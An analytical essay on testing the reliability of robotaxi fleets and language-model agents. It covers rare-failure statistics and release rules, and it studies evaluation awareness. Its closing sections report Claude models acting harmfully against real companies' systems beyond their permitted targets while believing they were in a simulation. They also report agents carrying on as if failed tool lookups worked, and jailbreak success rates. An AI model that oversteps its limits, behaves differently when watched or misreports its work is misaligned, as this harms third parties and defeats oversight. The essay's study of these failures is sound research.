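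Freeways have been the worst case. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove into freeway construction zones (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts another 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for the closed-lane incidents and for failing to stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

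The ban doesn't contradict the 95% reduction, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and so provides no evidence about freeway construction zones.

### Estimating how often conditions will be new

Power cuts, floods and roadworks raise the question of how many other unusual conditions the fleet has yet to meet. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War. If a tester has recorded N events and sorted them into types, and n₁ of those types have occurred exactly once, then

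chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N.

This is because exactly n₁ of the N events in the log have a type that no other event shares. Only these would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, so the next event should have about an n₁/N chance of being new.

For example, suppose a fleet logs 2,000 unusual events in a year, and 60 types occur once each. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is 60/2,000, or 3%. At about 40 unusual events a week, the fleet will meet a new type roughly every six days. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% estimate is about 2% to 4%.

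The Good-Turing estimate doesn't show how quickly the surprises will run out. That depends on how many types remain.

| Types not yet seen | Chance of each per unusual event | Total chance of a new type | Events needed to halve the total | Time at 2,000 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 3,333 | 3% | 2,300 | 14 months |
| 10,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 3% | 231,000 | 115 years |

The number of types that appear exactly twice in the log helps indicate how many are left. If 100 equally likely types are left, about 18 types should have occurred exactly twice, but if 10,000 are left, hardly any should have. A developer who finds 60 types seen once and almost none seen twice should expect new types to keep appearing for as long as the fleet operates.

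The estimate is also easy to distort. If the log records all 7,000 dark signals from one power cut as separate events, N rises to 9,000 and the estimate falls from 3% to 0.7%, although the fleet has met only one more event. The tester should count the power cut once. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. Waymo's cars had already handled dark signals and smaller power cuts before December 2025, so a log that put them all in one category would have contained nothing new that day, even though the number of cars affected at once was new.

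A new condition does not always cause a failure. If the fleet copes with 90% of new types, only 0.3% of unusual events in the example will be both new and mishandled. An assessor therefore also needs to know what share of new types the fleet copes with, and can measure that only by looking at how the cars handled each type the first time. Waymo's public downloads list crashes and miles but not the unusual conditions its cars meet, so outsiders cannot calculate that share or the share of unusual events that are new.

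### How bad a rare event would have to be

Advocates of releasing a system on a good average record can accept all these failures and still argue that the total harm is lower. Waymo's record implies 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A single rare event in the same period would have to cause comparable harm to 55 people to cancel that benefit, and the accounts of the power cut describe nothing close to that.

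Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis stopping in the road during an earthquake, flood or fire. If they kept ambulances and fire engines from reaching people across a city, the harm could exceed several years of prevented crashes. The average record helps little in judging that risk, because no fleet of this size has been through such a disaster. But the danger comes mainly from cars that stop in the road and can't get help, and a developer can fix that without withdrawing the fleet.

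The average is therefore a good reason to let the taxis keep running on the streets where it was measured, but a weak reason to add freeways, new software or thousands more cars without separate evidence.

### What release rules require

Waymo uses a safety case, not its average record, to decide when to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To build it, Waymo sorts the system's possible hazards into groups and sets acceptance criteria for each group. Its public data serve as a check after release.

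UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, explains how to build such a case. It sets no pass mark in miles or crashes. The developer must show that the argument covers the relevant hazards, have it independently assessed, and keep checking its assumptions against experience in the field. When the software changes, the developer must work out which parts of the argument still hold. The standard's weakness is that both the argument and the tests omit any hazard nobody thought of.

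UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, combines an audit of the manufacturer with tests on tracks and roads. It requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a more demanding standard than beating average drivers. Under a companion regulation, No. 156, the manufacturer must determine whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, seek approval again.

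The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational tests of autonomous weapons. If a system changes later, testers must repeat enough of these tests to confirm that its safety features still work. None of these documents treats a long record of good average performance as sufficient, and all of them require some new assessment when software changes.

California requires a developer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to operate commercially. The state's utilities commission separates pilot services that carry passengers free from services that charge fares (CPUC, 2026). According to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, the state's proposal for driverless lorries added a minimum of 500,000 test miles without a driver and a million test miles in total. Those miles provide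 useful experience but don't prove that a lorry is safe. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that a lorry crashes no more often than human drivers.

The state has also begun to regulate how companies respond to emergencies. They must now answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that ignore such an order risk losing their permits. These rules address the failures of December 2025 better than a limit on crashes per mile could.

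### What staged release can catch

Releasing new software to a few cars first limits the damage from a fault, but only if the fault appears before the next stage. Suppose 100 cars run a new version for two weeks, and each encounters a stopped school bus once a week. If the software illegally passes one bus in 100, those 200 encounters have an 87% chance of revealing the fault. If it illegally passes one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. If the release then expanded to 3,000 cars, they would illegally pass about three buses a week.

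Waymo's experience fits this pattern. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known illegal pass came on 22 September. During the smaller early stage of that release, either no illegal pass occurred or nobody noticed one. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

A small early stage of deployment also cannot reveal failures caused by fleet size. A hundred cars would never overwhelm 70 remote assistants for long. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller power cuts. After December it began changing them "to match our current scale". A developer that expands in stages should therefore retest its shared services at each new fleet size, even if the cars' software stays the same.

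### Evidence that would settle the question

The dispute is over whether a fleet with a good crash record also copes well with unusual conditions. If it usually does, regulators can rely mainly on the average; otherwise, they need to test performance in unusual conditions separately. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can have a good crash record and still handle unusual conditions poorly, but this evidence comes from a single company.

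To find out whether fleets with fewer injury crashes also mishandle fewer new types of event, regulators would need the same data from several companies: miles driven, crashes, and every unusual event, with its type and outcome. Comparing software versions within one fleet would give more cases, but the crash rate for each would be less certain. At Waymo's average rate, a version that drives 24 million miles would have about 16 injury crashes, and chance alone could move that number by eight in either direction.

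Failures that affect a whole fleet need a direct test, which would be cheap to run. On a quiet night, Waymo could send its remote assistants 800 simulated requests at once and time the answers. If each answer takes a minute and no car may wait more than two minutes, the company needs either 400 assistants or cars that ask for help at only about one dark signal in six. Having cars ask less often saves staff but removes a check, so the test should also measure how often the cars and the assistants misjudge a junction.

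Deaths will take longest to measure. At 4 million miles a week, it would take about 42 years to estimate a death rate near the national average to within 20%, although a growing fleet would shorten that time. Any such comparison requires knowing how far each fleet has driven, and only Waymo had published enough mileage data to be included in the institute's study.

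## Whether the methods work for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts through tools. It might look up a hotel booking in a company's database, change the dates and issue a refund, choosing each step based on the text it has received so far. A tester can treat the task, its wording and the state of the database as one point x in the test space, and the mix of user requests as the operational profile.

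Testing agents built on language models resembles testing vehicles in three ways: outcomes vary between runs, serious failures are rare, and developers decide after testing whether to release the system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off random word selection in models that allowed it. Results still differed between runs, which they attributed to causes such as rounding and server load.

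Parts of these methods are harder to apply to agents built on language models, because text has no agreed measure of distance and some users try to make the agent fail. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The same average, different agents

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its chance of completing a task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent with the same average can score much higher on this measure if its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks.

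| Chance of success | Average | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

As with vehicles A and B, a second attempt helps the agent in the top row, but a company should not assign the agent in the bottom row certain tasks because it always fails them.

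τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced the all-runs measure, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. For a task x with failure probability p(x), that chance is (1 − p(x))ᵏ. In the best-known result, given in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but on only 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2% of tasks.

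Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records. A program then checks whether the agent changed the right records and no others. Every model attempted every task 20 times. The last column is calculated from the other two.

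| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but a company could use them very differently. It could give GPT-6 Astra nearly half the tasks with some confidence and keep the rest for its staff. That confidence is limited because 20 successes are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 14%. With Kimi-K3, the company would have to check the results of most tasks.

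The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% of attempts at insurance tasks, so an insurer would learn little from its overall 32%. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so users may not notice the failures. On average, 80% of failures involved tool use. For example, an agent did not recover from a failed lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the lookup had worked.

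Repeated runs can also show the effects of an update. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times before and after a change and compares the results with paired statistical tests. This can reveal that an agent has become worse at some tasks even if its average performance is the same.

### Reworded tasks and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and on τ-bench's airline tasks. They ran each task five times, and also tried five rewordings, changes to data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20%. They scored the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of

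(2s − 1)²,

where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time should score 0. With only five runs, though, chance alone gives such a task an average score of 0.2, so the measure flatters erratic agents.

Even so, consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. This is surprising because in most machines a broken sensor normally does more harm than a change in how the operator phrases an order.

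The airline results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' confidence in their own work matched their results more closely, since some of the apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the answer key.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found that broken tools greatly reduce agents' task performance. They based their mix of faults on failures described in 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents. They then compared 450 runs with faults against matching runs without them. Faults lowered the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with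 20 billion.

The two results are compatible. About 91% of the faults in the second study were permanent, so retrying didn't help, and both models were fairly small. If the only tool that holds the answer is permanently broken, the task may be impossible, and a low score then reflects the task as much as the agent. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile. It matches the kinds of fault that people report, not how often tools break, so the 60% fall doesn't predict how an agent would perform in ordinary use.

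Fault tests can also make an agent look better than it is. In 27 of the 450 runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. In 17 of those, it never called a tool, so no fault could occur. *SSCBench* (2026) raises a related problem. If a tool returns a wrong account balance, a later lookup may show the right one, or the agent may never see anything that contradicts the error. A tester who records only the fault and the final outcome cannot tell whether the agent missed a chance to recover or never had one.

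### What "near" means for text

Every mapping method in the earlier sections uses a test result as evidence about nearby conditions. This is difficult with text because how close two instructions are in wording is a poor guide to how close they are in meaning. "Do not delete the old records" and "do now delete the old records" differ by one letter but mean opposite things, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word but make the same request.

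A tester can measure the distance between texts by using a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance depends on which network is used. Requests with similar meanings also need not have similar failure probabilities, as the rewording results show.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets levels of rewording by hand and combines them with repeated runs and tool faults in a single "reliability surface". Level 0.1 swaps synonyms and reorders constraints. Level 0.2 adds distracting details and corrections in the middle of the task. The surface is a useful summary, but level 0.2 is not necessarily twice as far from the original as level 0.1, so a margin measured on this scale has no fixed meaning.

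Boundary pairs transfer to agents built on language models better than margins do, because they don't require a measure of distance. A tester can change one word or one database entry, run both versions many times, and show an engineer that this change alone turns success into failure. But the tester cannot assume that untested requests between or around the pair will behave similarly, an assumption that let Mullins and others map a boundary with relatively few tests.

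### Users who want the agent to fail

A vehicle's weaknesses don't affect the ocean currents it meets, but an agent's weaknesses can change the requests it receives, because some users look for them. Suppose a certain sentence always makes an agent reveal a customer's data, and people type it by accident once in 100 million requests. At a million requests a day, the agent leaks data about once every 100 days. If someone posts the sentence online and one request in 10,000 then contains it, the agent leaks data 100 times a day. The agent is the same and p(x) is the same at every point, but the operational profile has changed.

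Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, so their figures describe ordinary users. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes attackers by assuming that a fraction η of users are adversarial and that the others cause almost no failures. The overall failure rate is then roughly η times the attackers' success rate. In the paper's experiments, attackers got the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to break its safety rules in 5% to 25% of attempts at a given turn. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the overall rate would be 0.005% to 0.025%.

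### A learned scale of nearness to failure

SCARCE estimates such rates by subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A refusal to answer a harmful question has no obvious equivalent of the placement error that served as the sensor-placing vehicle's score. SCARCE learns one from examples:

1. A separate model, Llama Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads each response. Its internal activity gives the response a position in a space of many dimensions.
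2. A formula, which Wang and colleagues call a ruler, converts that position into a single score for nearness to known failures.
3. Subset simulation uses this score to estimate how often responses reach a chosen level.
4. Labelled examples correct for the difference between a high score and a real failure.

The correction is

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are real failures and recall is the share of real failures that score high. If 0.004% of responses score high, half of them are real failures, and a quarter of all real failures score high, the failure rate is 0.004% × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.008%.

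With the best measure of nearness, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%, so the experiment cannot establish that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%. A measure that had worked well on images of handwritten digits was off by 57% here, which suggests that the measure has to be chosen separately for each kind of system.

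The method also has to be recalibrated for each kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a different style of attack with the old correction, the error was about 42%. New labelled examples reduced the error to 2.9%, but developers can't collect such examples for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The method guarantees mathematically, at 95% confidence, that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits false alarms, but a safety assessor would prefer a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which the method does not provide. The estimate will also be wrong by a factor of ten, however well the sampling works, if attackers make up one user in 100 instead of the assumed one in 1,000.

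### Forecasting failures from tests that pass

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a method that needs no measure of distance. They measure the probability that the model will fail on each test request, which can be tiny but above zero even if the model never fails during the test. Then they forecast the highest of these probabilities among a much larger number of requests.

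The forecast relies on a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test requests. Each tenfold increase in requests therefore shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. In this made-up example the factor is two thirds.

| Requests | Highest expected failure probability | Base-10 logarithm |
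|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 requests will probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or the first decade.

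The method takes more computation for agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a short, fixed answer directly from the model. But an agent that takes 50 actions can fail in so many ways that the tester would have to run every task many times to estimate even moderately small probabilities. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when attackers adapt their requests to the model.

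### Agents that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that an agent acts the same in a test as in use. This may not hold if the model can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise tests, although the ranking of models can depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts in the comparison.

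A model's responses are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models. Given a random pair of one test prompt and one real prompt, they could use each model's internal activity to pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one. The signal may partly reflect style, because the tests were benchmark questions and the real prompts were ordinary chats.

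Developers still track how often models say they are being tested, because such statements are easy to find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says this during safety tests and during real traffic. A higher rate in the tests suggests that they look contrived, but the report warns that a model that says nothing may still be aware of being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

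Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to misbehave in some cases. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar work in which such changes altered how readily a model complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

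Simple arithmetic shows why both abilities matter. Let d be the share of tests that an agent treats as tests, and f the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. If it fails with probability p_T when it treats a task as a test and p_R when it treats it as real, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in testing = (d − f)(p_R − p_T).

Suppose d is 90%, f is 5%, p_T is 0.1% and p_R is 2%. Testing gives a failure rate of 0.29%, but the rate in use is 1.9%. More test runs would make the test estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use. The difference disappears if the agent can't tell tests from real tasks, or if it behaves the same in both.

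### Models told they were in a simulation

Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in a September 2026 publication suggest that an agent may behave worse in a test, although the usual worry is that it behaves better. Evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulated security exercise without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models acted on real companies' systems.

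One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. At one decision point, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to 88% when the signs of a real network were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing on the same course. So a tester can't assume that changing what a model says about its situation will change what it does.

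The condition that mattered also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Further evidence that the target was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%, while a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%. A tester who varied only the evidence of realism would have concluded that the model's behaviour was fixed.

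Short tests can also mislead, since the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These rates are hard to translate into risk. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. The results also estimate p(x) only for a small part of the test space, and nobody knows π(x) there, meaning how often similar conditions arise in use.

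Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no sign of behaviour this serious. None included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted way to succeed. The company has since added one.

### Old problems or new ones

An engineer who has tested vehicles could fairly say that most of this is familiar. Keyport showed that simulated and real conditions differ, and margins for vehicles also depended on the choice of units. Attackers are a standard concern in computer security. Machines that detect tests are not new either. In 2015 investigators revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only when the software detected a laboratory test, and measurements on the road exposed the difference. On this view, agents need more runs, better records of real use, and tests that look like real work.

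The argument that agents are different also starts from the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, so an inspector could in principle find it and a regulator could forbid it. A language model's ability to recognise a test comes from training, may never show in the model's stated reasoning, and can change with the next version. A slightly inaccurate simulation of the sea also introduces the same error for every vehicle tested in it, whereas an agent can respond to the fact that the sea is simulated. Attackers add a further difficulty because they read about failures and cause them again.

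For most everyday failures, repeated runs, rewording and fault injection work on agents with little change, though too few developers use them. These methods are weakest for rare and deliberate harm, where the result depends on how the agent interprets its situation and on what attackers will try. A larger test of the same kind may not help in those cases.

### Comparing tests with use

A developer could measure directly whether an agent acts differently in tests. With users' permission, it would randomly assign each ordinary request to either the live service or an exact copy of the company's tools and records, without telling the agent which. Any difference in failure rates would come from the copy or from the agent's response to it. The developer would need about 2,300 requests in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, and about 2.4 million in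 each to distinguish two failures in 100,000 from one.

Learned scales of how close an agent is to failing need a different check. The tester would build the scale from some kinds of failure, use it to choose new tasks that the agent should be close to failing, and see whether the agent fails them more often than tasks chosen at random. The check is valid only if the new failures are of kinds that the tester didn't use to build the scale.

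Before release, the developer would publish a forecast of the rate of failures caused by attacks, then compare it with the rate recorded each month. If the recorded rate stayed near the forecast, the ordinary methods would be adequate. If it started near the forecast but climbed as users learned which attacks worked, the developer would need to update the operational profile continually, and a test before release would be valid for only a short time.

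The random comparison can't cover the most dangerous situations, because no developer should give an agent a real opportunity to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Evidence about those situations will have to come from accidents and from copies of the situations that the agent can't distinguish from the real ones.
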